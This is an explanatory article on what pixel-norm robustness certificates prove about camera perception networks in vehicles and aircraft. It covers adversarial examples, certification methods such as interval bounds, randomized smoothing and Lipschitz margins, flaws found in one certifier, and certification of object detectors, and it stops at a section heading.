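# What pixel-norm robustness certificates establish about perception safety

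## Camera perception, small image changes and safety

A pixel-norm robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays the same under every change to one particular input image that is smaller than a stated size. A formula over the pixel values gives the size of a change. People usually want such a proof to make vehicles that steer by camera safer, but researchers disagree about how much it helps.

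### Perception networks in cars and aircraft

A perception network is a neural network that turns camera images into labels, object boxes or position estimates. Engineers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect images paired with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs on those images are close to the answers. Cars use perception networks to read traffic signs, find pedestrians and other vehicles, and mark out the lane. In aircraft, the best-studied uses are finding the runway during a landing and following the painted centre line on the ground.

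The simplest kind of camera perception model is the classifier, which gives a whole image one label from a fixed list. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of sign photographs, has 43 classes. A classifier for it computes a score for each class and picks the label with the highest score. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) surveys driving tasks that include lane segmentation, which amounts to classifying each pixel as lane or not lane.

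An object detector takes an image that may hold several objects or none and outputs a set of boxes, each with a position, a size and a label. A car's software locates pedestrians this way, and a landing system can locate a runway the same way. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage landing system for use between 6,000 and 280 metres before the runway threshold. A detector first draws a box around the runway. The software crops the image to that box, and a second stage finds key features such as the runway's four corners. The last stage calculates the aircraft's position and attitude from those points, which ordinary geometry can do without machine learning.

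A position estimator outputs measurements instead of labels or boxes. The standard example is TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system from Boeing that Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested in simulation for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Its network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. Both terms refer to the aircraft's deviation from the line, not to mistakes by the network. A conventional controller then uses the estimates to steer. In the version that *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) analyses, the steering angle is −0.74 times the estimated cross-track error minus 0.44 times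 the estimated heading error, so a wrong estimate directly changes the steering command.

### Images as numbers, and the size of a change

In a greyscale image, each pixel is one number for brightness, by convention from 0 for black to 1 for white. Colour needs three numbers per pixel. Cameras usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 converts it to the 0 to 1 scale, so the smallest change a stored image can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. The network receives only a list of these numbers in a fixed order. For example, the taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, so its input is a list of 216,000 numbers.

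Researchers measure how far apart two images are by subtracting one list of pixel values from the other and reducing the differences to a single number, called a pixel norm. For example, an image of three grey pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), might be altered to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The first pixel is unchanged, the second is brighter by 0.3 and the third is darker by 0.4. Three pixel norms are in common use.

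| Measure | Rule | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ ("L-infinity") | the largest difference in any one pixel | 0.4 |
| L2 | the square root of the sum of the squared differences | √(0² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 |
| L0 | the number of pixels that differ | 2 |

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. It is one of the Lp norms, which are computed by raising the absolute differences to the power p, adding them up and taking the p-th root. L∞ is the limit as p grows. L0, the number of altered pixels, is not strictly a norm because doubling a change doesn't double that number, but the literature treats it alongside the others.

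The measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In a greyscale image 1,024 pixels square, turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both L∞ and L2. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 instead gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 102.4. A distance therefore means little unless the measure is stated. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a handwritten 7. The images within an L∞ distance of 1 from it include an all-black one and an all-white one, but within an L2 distance of 1, only a few pixels can change much.

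All the images within a given distance of a starting image form a ball around it, and the distance is the ball's radius. For L∞ and a radius of 0.1, the ball around the three-pixel image contains every image whose first pixel is between 0.1 and 0.3, second between 0.4 and 0.6, and third between 0.8 and 1. For real images, the ball contains far too many images to test one by one. Even with a radius of 2/255, most of the 216,000 numbers in a taxiing image can take five different values, and every combination is a different image. If somebody has proved that a network's output is the same for every image in the ball, the ball is called a certified ball.

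### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a well-trained network can give nearly identical images different labels, contrary to what most researchers had assumed. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change, measured in L2, that would produce the wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the search found an altered image that people could hardly tell from the original. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled one whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065. Szegedy and colleagues named such images adversarial examples, and the term now covers any input deliberately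 altered to make a network err.

Random noise does much less damage than changes tailored to the network. On handwritten digits, a tailored distortion of about 0.06 brought the network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the network still got 51% of them right. A network can therefore do well on noisy test images and still fail on a change many times smaller. Other networks, including ones trained on entirely separate data, also misclassified some of the altered images, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained network.

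Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny pixel changes can alter a classifier's output because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and that the weights have an average magnitude of m. Raise each pixel by a small amount ε where its weight is positive, and lower it by ε where its weight is negative. No pixel has moved by more than ε, so the L∞ size of the change is ε, but the score has risen by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.004, m = 0.01 and n = 216,000, the rise is about 8.6. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave enough like them for the same attack to work. Their attack changed a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon" by changing each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can hold. Researchers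 are still studying the cause, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites several other proposed explanations.

### Driving as the motive, and the missing specification

None of these experiments concerned driving. Driving became a standard motivation when researchers began trying to prove that a given image has no adversarial examples near it. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) opened with the perception module of a self-driving car. It illustrated the danger with small photographs of cars that a network labelled as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse after slight changes to the pixels. Huang and colleagues had in mind a system in which a classifier reports a speed limit or a stop sign and a controller acts on the report. Albarghouthi's textbook also introduces robustness with a car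 that follows traffic signs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the altered street sign perhaps the most common motivating scenario in the field, though they doubt its realism.

Verifying a program normally means proving that it meets a specification, an exact statement of what it should do. For a program that computes factorials, the specification is the mathematical definition of the factorial. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that image classification tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense". Ideally a classifier would agree with a human observer, but nobody can write a formula for what a person would say about every possible grid of pixels, which, as Albarghouthi remarks, is why people use a learned network in the first place. For position estimators, a surveyor can measure an aircraft's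 distance from the centre line, but describing every image that a camera might record at that distance, in any weather and on any runway, raises the same difficulty. The lack of a specification is a particular problem in aviation, where software approval relies on tracing behaviour back to what engineers specified. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), assurance for a neural network component is often reduced in practice to an evaluation on images held back from training.

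Researchers who want a proof have therefore looked for a property that they can state exactly, and the one they have studied most is local robustness. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define it as follows. Let F be a classifier, x an image and ε a radius. F is ε-locally robust at x, for a chosen norm, if

for every image x′: ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

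In words, every image within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. A certificate is a proof of this statement for one network, one image, one norm and one radius. Some methods bound the network's output over all these images. Others sample noisy copies of the image, and their proofs hold only with a stated high probability. Requiring identical outputs is too strict for a position estimator, because almost any change to the image will shift a measurement slightly, so the definition has to allow a tolerance that suits the application.

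This definition still relies on human judgement in the choice of ε. Huang and colleagues assume that the user can pick a region around the image in which a person would give every image the same label, and Mangal and colleagues explain that small balls are preferred because people should not notice the changes. The formula compares the network's output at one image with its output at another and does not include the true label. Albarghouthi replaces F(x) with the image's correct label, which also requires the network to be right about the original.

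### Network errors and hazards

Huang and colleagues call a classification "safe" when the label does not change within the chosen region. Safety engineers use the word more broadly and start from hazards. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), as reproduced by Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Eclipse's guidance adds that the failure of an individual element is not a hazard. For a vehicle, a hazard is a state that can hurt people, such as a car closing on a pedestrian too fast to stop. A network error is only a wrong output, such as a missed pedestrian, a misread sign or an estimate that is two metres out.

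Perception errors and hazards can each occur without the other. A car may misread a sign in one image, read it correctly in the next, and never change speed. It may also detect a pedestrian perfectly and brake too late. In the TaxiNet trials, Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Fremont and colleagues ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, many of them starting well off the line, and required the aircraft to come within 1.5 metres in the first ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs. In 9.1% it left the runway, which is plainly a hazard, and in the remaining third or so it broke the requirement but stayed on the runway. When the researchers repeated the failed runs and gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every run succeeded. The network's errors therefore caused the failures, but the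 severity of the result varied greatly from run to run.

A safety claim has to mention the vehicle, whereas local robustness concerns the output of one network near one image. For example, the first property that *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* sets out to prove is that the aircraft will not leave the runway. The terminology can be confusing. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which also studies taxiing, uses "error" to mean an excessive deviation from the centre line, which is a state of the aircraft rather than a mistake in the network's output.

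Opinion is divided on whether certificates matter for hazards. One side argues that the errors to fear on a road or a runway come from poor light, shadows, covered signs and unfamiliar objects, which change an image in ways that fall outside any small pixel-norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues add that designers must build control systems that can safely handle a missed sign anyway, and question the value of resisting imperceptible changes if the network then does worse on unaltered signs.

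Mangal and colleagues argue that resistance to small pixel changes is a minimal requirement for any network in a security-critical role, and that a certificate guarantees this resistance for every change within its radius, including attacks not yet invented. They add that certificates bound a network's sensitivity around images like those used to train and test it, and that a more robust perception network can support stronger guarantees for the whole vehicle.

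## What a certificate proves and how it is computed

A certificate proves that a network F gives every image within a radius ε of an image x, in a chosen norm, the same label it gives x. Retraining the network produces a new F, which needs new proofs. If the next camera frame is farther than ε from x, the proof does not cover it. A proof at one radius also covers every smaller radius, and some proofs carry over to another norm. For example, a proof for L∞ also holds for L2 at the same radius, because no single pixel can change by more than the L2 size of the whole change.

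*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a certificate as a bound on the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. Some programs take ε as given and try to prove that no input within ε of x has a different label. Others compute a safe radius r for the image. A program that needs ε can also find a radius by testing different values. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tries radii from 0 to 16/255 and records the largest one that passes.

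Most methods work with the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The label stays the same as long as the margin is positive, so a proof has to show that the smallest margin in the ball is above zero. On test images, where the correct class is known, researchers usually compute the margin from that class's score instead. A positive minimum then proves that the network classifies every image in the ball correctly.

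### Sound, complete and incomplete certifiers

A certifier is sound if it issues a certificate only when the claim it certifies is true. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a certifier complete if it also produces a counterexample whenever the claim is false, which is an image inside the ball that gets a different label. An incomplete certifier may return "unknown" even when every image in the ball gets the same label.

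The running time of complete certifiers can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most networks in this field use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding local robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete. In practice, complete certifiers run under a time limit, so they too can end without an answer.

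A failed proof therefore does not mean that an attack exists. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an L∞ radius of 2/255, a strong suite of attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images. Yet a leading complete verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. The network may well have been robust around most of those images.

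*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the annual competition for these tools is scored. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. The right answer is often unknown in advance, so when two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the alleged counterexample to check whether it breaks the property.

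### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest certifier replaces every pixel value with an interval and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer. A toy network with two pixels, x1 and x2, is enough to show the steps:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- margin = h1 + h2 − 0.2

For the image (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 0.2, h2 is 0.5 and the margin is 0.5. Now take the L∞ ball of radius 0.1.

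1. The first pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The difference x1 − x2 is therefore between 0 and 0.4, and x1 + x2 − 0.5 is between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. Neither interval contains a negative number, so the ReLU steps leave both as they are.
4. The margin is at least 0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. This is positive, so the image gets its certificate.

The true minimum is 0.3. The interval method gives a lower value because h1 is smallest when the second pixel is 0.5, whereas h2 is smallest when that pixel is 0.3. The last step adds these two minimums, although no single image produces both. At a radius of 0.2, the same looseness makes the proof fail.

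| L∞ radius | Lower bound from intervals | True minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | certified |
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | robust, but uncertified |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | not robust |

At a radius of 0.3, the image (0.3, 0.3) is a counterexample, with a margin of −0.1. At 0.2 there is no counterexample, but the interval method returns a negative bound at both radii, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. For the original image, it certifies only radii below 0.15, although the network is robust at every radius below 0.25. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) note in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that incomplete verifiers like this one commonly lose more precision as the network gets deeper or the radius gets larger.

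### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation reduces the loss of precision by storing, for every unit in the network, formulas in terms of earlier units as well as an interval. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for a widely used certifier called DeepPoly. Sums and constant multiples need no approximation. If the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, the certifier encloses the ReLU's bent curve between two straight lines. It then substitutes the formulas backwards, layer by layer, until it has a bound in terms of the pixels alone.

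In the toy network at radius 0.2, the input to h1 is z = x1 − x2, which runs from −0.2 to 0.6. The line 0.75z + 0.15 lies above the ReLU over that range. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. The other unit, h2, always has a positive input, so it equals x1 + x2 − 0.5 exactly. Substituting the lower line for h1 gives

margin ≥ α(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.2 = (1 + α)x1 + (1 − α)x2 − 0.7.

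The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.2, where it equals −0.1 + 0.2α. Setting α = 0, as in the DeepPoly rules that Singh and colleagues describe, gives a bound of −0.1, which is no better than the interval bound. Setting α = 1 raises the bound to 0.1, which is the true minimum and is enough to certify the image. The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, searches for good values of such parameters automatically.

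When no choice of lines is good enough, branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases. Here the natural split is on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 is at least x2, the ReLU changes nothing, the margin is 2x1 − 0.7, and its minimum is 0.1. If x1 is at most x2, h1 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.7. Both pixels are then at least 0.4, so the minimum is again 0.1. The certifier must enforce x1 ≤ x2 in the second case, because otherwise it would allow x2 = 0.2 and the minimum would drop to −0.1. A network with n undecided ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is why the running time can be exponential.

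### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on many such noisy copies, and picks the label that comes up most often. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every image within the L2 radius

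r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof calculates how far a change to the image could reduce the winning class's share of the vote in the worst case. In a two-class example, f labels 90% of the noisy copies of x as A. An attacker then shifts the image by some distance, and the noisy copies shift with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the classifier that loses the most votes for A, among all those consistent with the 90% vote, has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Its new share of votes for A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − distance/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 leaves A with 61% of the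 votes, and a shift of 0.64 leaves it with half. Every other classifier with the same original vote keeps at least as large a share, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network. No tighter bound is possible from the vote alone.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 100 noisy copies to choose the label and 10,000 more to estimate its probability, and accepts a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong. With σ = 0.25 and the simplification pB = 1 − pA, a radius of 0.25 requires a lower limit of about 84%. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the limit is only 99.93%, so the radius cannot exceed about 0.8. Over 10,000 test images, the allowed error rate permits about ten wrong certificates on average.

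The certificate applies to g, the voting procedure. If a vehicle has no time for thousands of runs on each frame and runs f only once, the certificate gives it no guarantee.

### Lipschitz margins

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If an image has margin M and the margin's Lipschitz constant is at most K, the label cannot change within a radius of M/K. In the toy network, the first layer can stretch an L2 change by at most √2, the ReLU steps cannot stretch it, and the final sum can stretch it by at most another √2. Multiplying these factors gives K = 2. The margin of 0.5 therefore certifies an L2 radius of 0.25, and the nearest point where the margin reaches zero is about 0.255 away.

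For a classifier with several classes, Brau and colleagues give the L2 radius as M/(√2 × L), where M is the gap between the two highest scores and L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. The √2 is needed because the highest score can fall while the second-highest rises. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network and one division.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing L exactly is NP-hard, so researchers multiply the constants of the separate layers instead. For an ordinary network, the product is usually far too large because a single change to the input rarely causes the worst case in every layer, and the certified radius shrinks to almost nothing. Researchers therefore design every layer to have a constant of at most 1, often by using matrices that rotate or reflect a list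 of numbers without stretching it. Training must then also produce large margins. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The network with bounded layers has a certified radius of about 0.24.

This approach limits which network designs can be used. Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind most current AI systems, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those for convolutional networks, an older design that applies small filters across the image. They also show that smoothing relies on a Lipschitz bound, since Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance for any base network.

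### Certificates in training, testing and operation

Researchers use these methods at three stages of a network's life, starting with training. Engineers can penalise the network during training whenever the lower bound on a margin is too small, which makes it easier to certify later. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that, surprisingly, the loosest bounds, those from intervals, train the best networks because they vary more smoothly as the network changes. Recent methods combine these bounds with ordinary attacks. The combination is no longer a sound bound, but this does no harm during training because a separate certifier checks the finished network.

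After training, researchers measure the network's robustness by running the certifier on a set of test images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that this gives no guarantee for the balls around other images. A high score on the test set is statistical evidence that similar new images will also be certifiable.

A vehicle would need a certificate for the image its camera has just taken, and Lipschitz methods are fast enough to provide one. The certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) takes about 8 milliseconds per output, whatever the size of the network, once it has computed the Lipschitz bounds. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that complete verification of sets of small test images can take many hours. A run-time certificate can establish only that the prediction is stable, because there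 is no correct label in operation.

### Verified robust accuracy and current scores

The usual measure of a certifiable classifier is its verified robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius. An image that the network gets wrong counts as a failure, however stable the wrong label is. Verified robust accuracy is a lower limit on the share of images that are both correctly labeled and robust. Accuracy under attack gives an upper limit, since a stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one failed. For the best CIFAR-10 network of Melis and colleagues at an L∞ radius of 2/255, verified robust accuracy is 65.08% and accuracy under attack is 68.39%, so the true share lies in a range about three points wide. The network's accuracy on unperturbed images is 79.21%.

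Larger images are harder to certify. ImageNet, the other standard test, contains photographs in 1,000 classes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest ImageNet scores so far for Lipschitz methods, using networks with bounded layers and up to two billion parameters. The table gives leading results from 2026 comparisons for certificates without a statistical error rate.

| Images | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Verified robust accuracy | Source |
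|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | SortNet, in Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

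SortNet, an older design with a built-in Lipschitz bound, still led the comparison at 8/255. The L2 scores for CIFAR-10 come from a network trained on extra, computer-generated images, while the L∞ scores come from networks trained only on the standard training set. Rows with different norms would not be comparable even with the same training data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an L2 certificate at 36/255 guarantees an L∞ radius of only about 0.65/255. An L∞ certificate at 2/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 2/255.

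Smoothing does better on ImageNet, although its statistical guarantee is weaker. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 37% verified robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 1, with 57% clean accuracy. Newer versions use a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before a standard classifier labels it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that these versions still have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, but take 9 to 12 times as long as its own method.

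Certifiable networks are also much less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered photographs. The standard classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) labels 88.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 57.0% for the best network in the table. These scores are all for classifiers; detectors and position estimators need other definitions of a stable output.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

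Researchers disagree about whether this lag is unavoidable. Within any one method, greater robustness means lower accuracy. In smoothing, more noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Hu and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks of the same size for different radii, and clean accuracy was 16 points lower for the one with the larger radius. De Palma concludes that provable robustness still reduces standard performance significantly, while robustness against known attacks reduces it less. Melis and colleagues' figures support that contrast. Their attack-resistant network for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255 has a clean accuracy of 88.67%, more than nine points above its certifiable counterpart. Much of the accuracy loss therefore seems to come from requiring a proof,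 and better proof methods could reduce it.

Several findings suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same comparison at an L∞ radius of 0.1 shows a loss of only 0.22 points. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the L∞ distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour and found a minimum of 0.33. Balls of radius 0.1 around these images therefore never overlap, so a function that labels every ball correctly exists. This does not show that training can find such a function, or that it would label new images correctly.

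More data and larger networks can also raise clean accuracy and verified robust accuracy together. Hu and colleagues doubled the size of a CIFAR-10 network trained with generated images. Clean accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.7%, and verified robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 rose from 79.2% to 81.7%. Without the generated images, further growth raised clean accuracy but lowered verified robust accuracy, which they attribute to the small size of the dataset. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, each further gain of five points needs twice as many additional images as the one before.

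These results suggest that, with the method, network size and data fixed, a designer should expect to lose some accuracy in exchange for a larger certified radius. That loss has shrunk as all three have improved, and none of these results establishes a minimum for it.

### When the proof does not fit the program

The theorems behind certificates concern exact real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so nearly every operation rounds its result. Rounding can push a certifier's bound to the wrong side of zero and can also change the network's own output. Some tools account for this. PyRAT's developers, whose tool came third in the 2025 competition, state that its bounds remain sound under floating-point arithmetic. Two programs can also compute different outputs for the same network and input. Some tools in the competition submitted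 counterexamples whose listed outputs differed from those the organisers' software computed, so the organisers ignored the listed outputs and ran the network themselves.

Approximations can cause larger errors than rounding. Many Lipschitz certifiers use power iteration to estimate how much a layer can stretch its input. They start with a random vector, apply the layer's matrix repeatedly, and measure how much the result grows. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small. The radius is the margin divided by a multiple of L, so it comes out too large. An estimate of 0.8 for a true constant of 1 would inflate every radius by a quarter. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt. It uses low-precision arithmetic during training, so the validity of its constant depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole process.

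Tobler and colleagues found three exploitable flaws in an existing Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues. One came from a constant, 10⁻⁹, that the certifier added to avoid dividing by zero. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with no special robustness and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last layer, which leaves the outputs essentially unchanged. As the weights in the second-to-last layer shrank, the constant came to dominate the calculation. The certifier then reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, but Tobler's team constructed adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

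Another flaw made the program certify, at every radius, any image whose class scores were all equal. Such an image lies on the boundary between classes, where the slightest change can alter the label, and an attacker who knows the network can search for one. The last flaw was that when weights were extremely small, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constants zero, which implies an infinite radius.

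As a replacement, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that mathematically checks whether code meets its specification. Their program computes with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. It also replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the stretching factor from above, so stopping early can make the certified radius smaller than necessary but never too large. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra. The verified program scores almost as well as the unverified one. On an MNIST network at an L2 radius of 0.3, its verified robust accuracy was 95.40%, 0.01 percentage points lower.

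This certifier needs more computing time and restricts the choice of network. Calculating the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. The certifier handles only simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and the CIFAR-10 network of this type reached 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% verified robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.141. A tool by Singh and colleagues covers a wider range of designs. It automatically checks a certifier's mathematical rules, but not the large software libraries that implement them.

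Even the Dafny version's specification describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues have not extended the proof to the rounded outputs of a deployed network, which they leave to future research.

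## Certificates for object detectors and position estimators

Cars and aircraft use perception mostly to locate objects, so their networks often output boxes and positions instead of a single label. A label either changes or stays the same, but box coordinates shift slightly with almost any change to the image, and a detector can also add or drop whole boxes. Researchers therefore have to decide which output changes matter before they try to prove that a detector's output is stable.

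### Defining a stable detection

The usual measure of how well a predicted box fits an object is the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Suppose an object fills a box 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A common threshold for a correct box is 0.5, which a box of the right size still meets when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

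A specification can require that the detector still finds the object. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one box in the final output to have the right class and enough overlap with the true box, and calls a failure "object disappearance". *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) requires exactly one box, with the right class, a high enough class score and a high enough IoU. A specification can also forbid detections of objects that aren't there. For a position estimator, the natural requirement is that the estimate stays within a tolerance of the true value, such as half a metre.

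A certificate for any one of these properties leaves other errors possible.

| Certified property | Errors that can still occur |
|---|---|
| Some box still reports the object | The box is in the wrong place or has the wrong size |
| That box's IoU stays above 0.5 | The detector misses other objects or invents new ones |
| The detector invents no objects | It misses real ones |
| The estimated distance from the centre line stays within tolerance | The estimated heading is wrong |

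A car that brakes for pedestrians needs guarantees that its detector won't miss pedestrians, which could lead the car to hit someone, and won't report pedestrians who aren't there, which could make the car brake hard on an empty road.

### Removing duplicate boxes

Most detectors, including the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, predict far more boxes than there are objects, and several boxes usually surround the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It discards boxes with low confidence scores, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

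Deleting overlapping boxes makes a proof harder because a tiny change in one score can decide which box survives. Suppose box A has a score of 0.80 and an IoU of 0.70 with the object, while box B has a score of 0.78 and an IoU of 0.45. The two overlap heavily, so the detector keeps A and deletes B. A small change to the image lowers A's score to 0.79 and raises B's to 0.81. Box A has hardly changed, but the detector now deletes it and outputs only B, whose IoU is below the 0.5 threshold. A proof therefore has to cover every box that could compete with the good one.

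Brückner and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by considering images with a single object, for which the detector can output the highest-scoring box. But bounds on the scores may not determine which box that is. If one score lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either box could score higher. Their method keeps every box that could have the highest score and issues a certificate only if all of them meet the specification. They leave images with several objects to future work.

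Liu and colleagues include the full duplicate-removal step but give a weaker guarantee. They run the detector on randomly altered copies of the image to estimate the range of each output number. An optimisation program then checks whether some box stays correct throughout that range and whether a bad box could delete it. This method can show, with a given confidence, that the detector finds the object under at least a given share of random changes. When the share and confidence are both 99%, their formula for estimating the ranges requires about 2,000 samples.

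Such a guarantee allows failures in the remaining 1%, and adversarial examples can be far rarer than that. Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but its guarantee covers every image in the ball.

### Interval bounds on box coordinates

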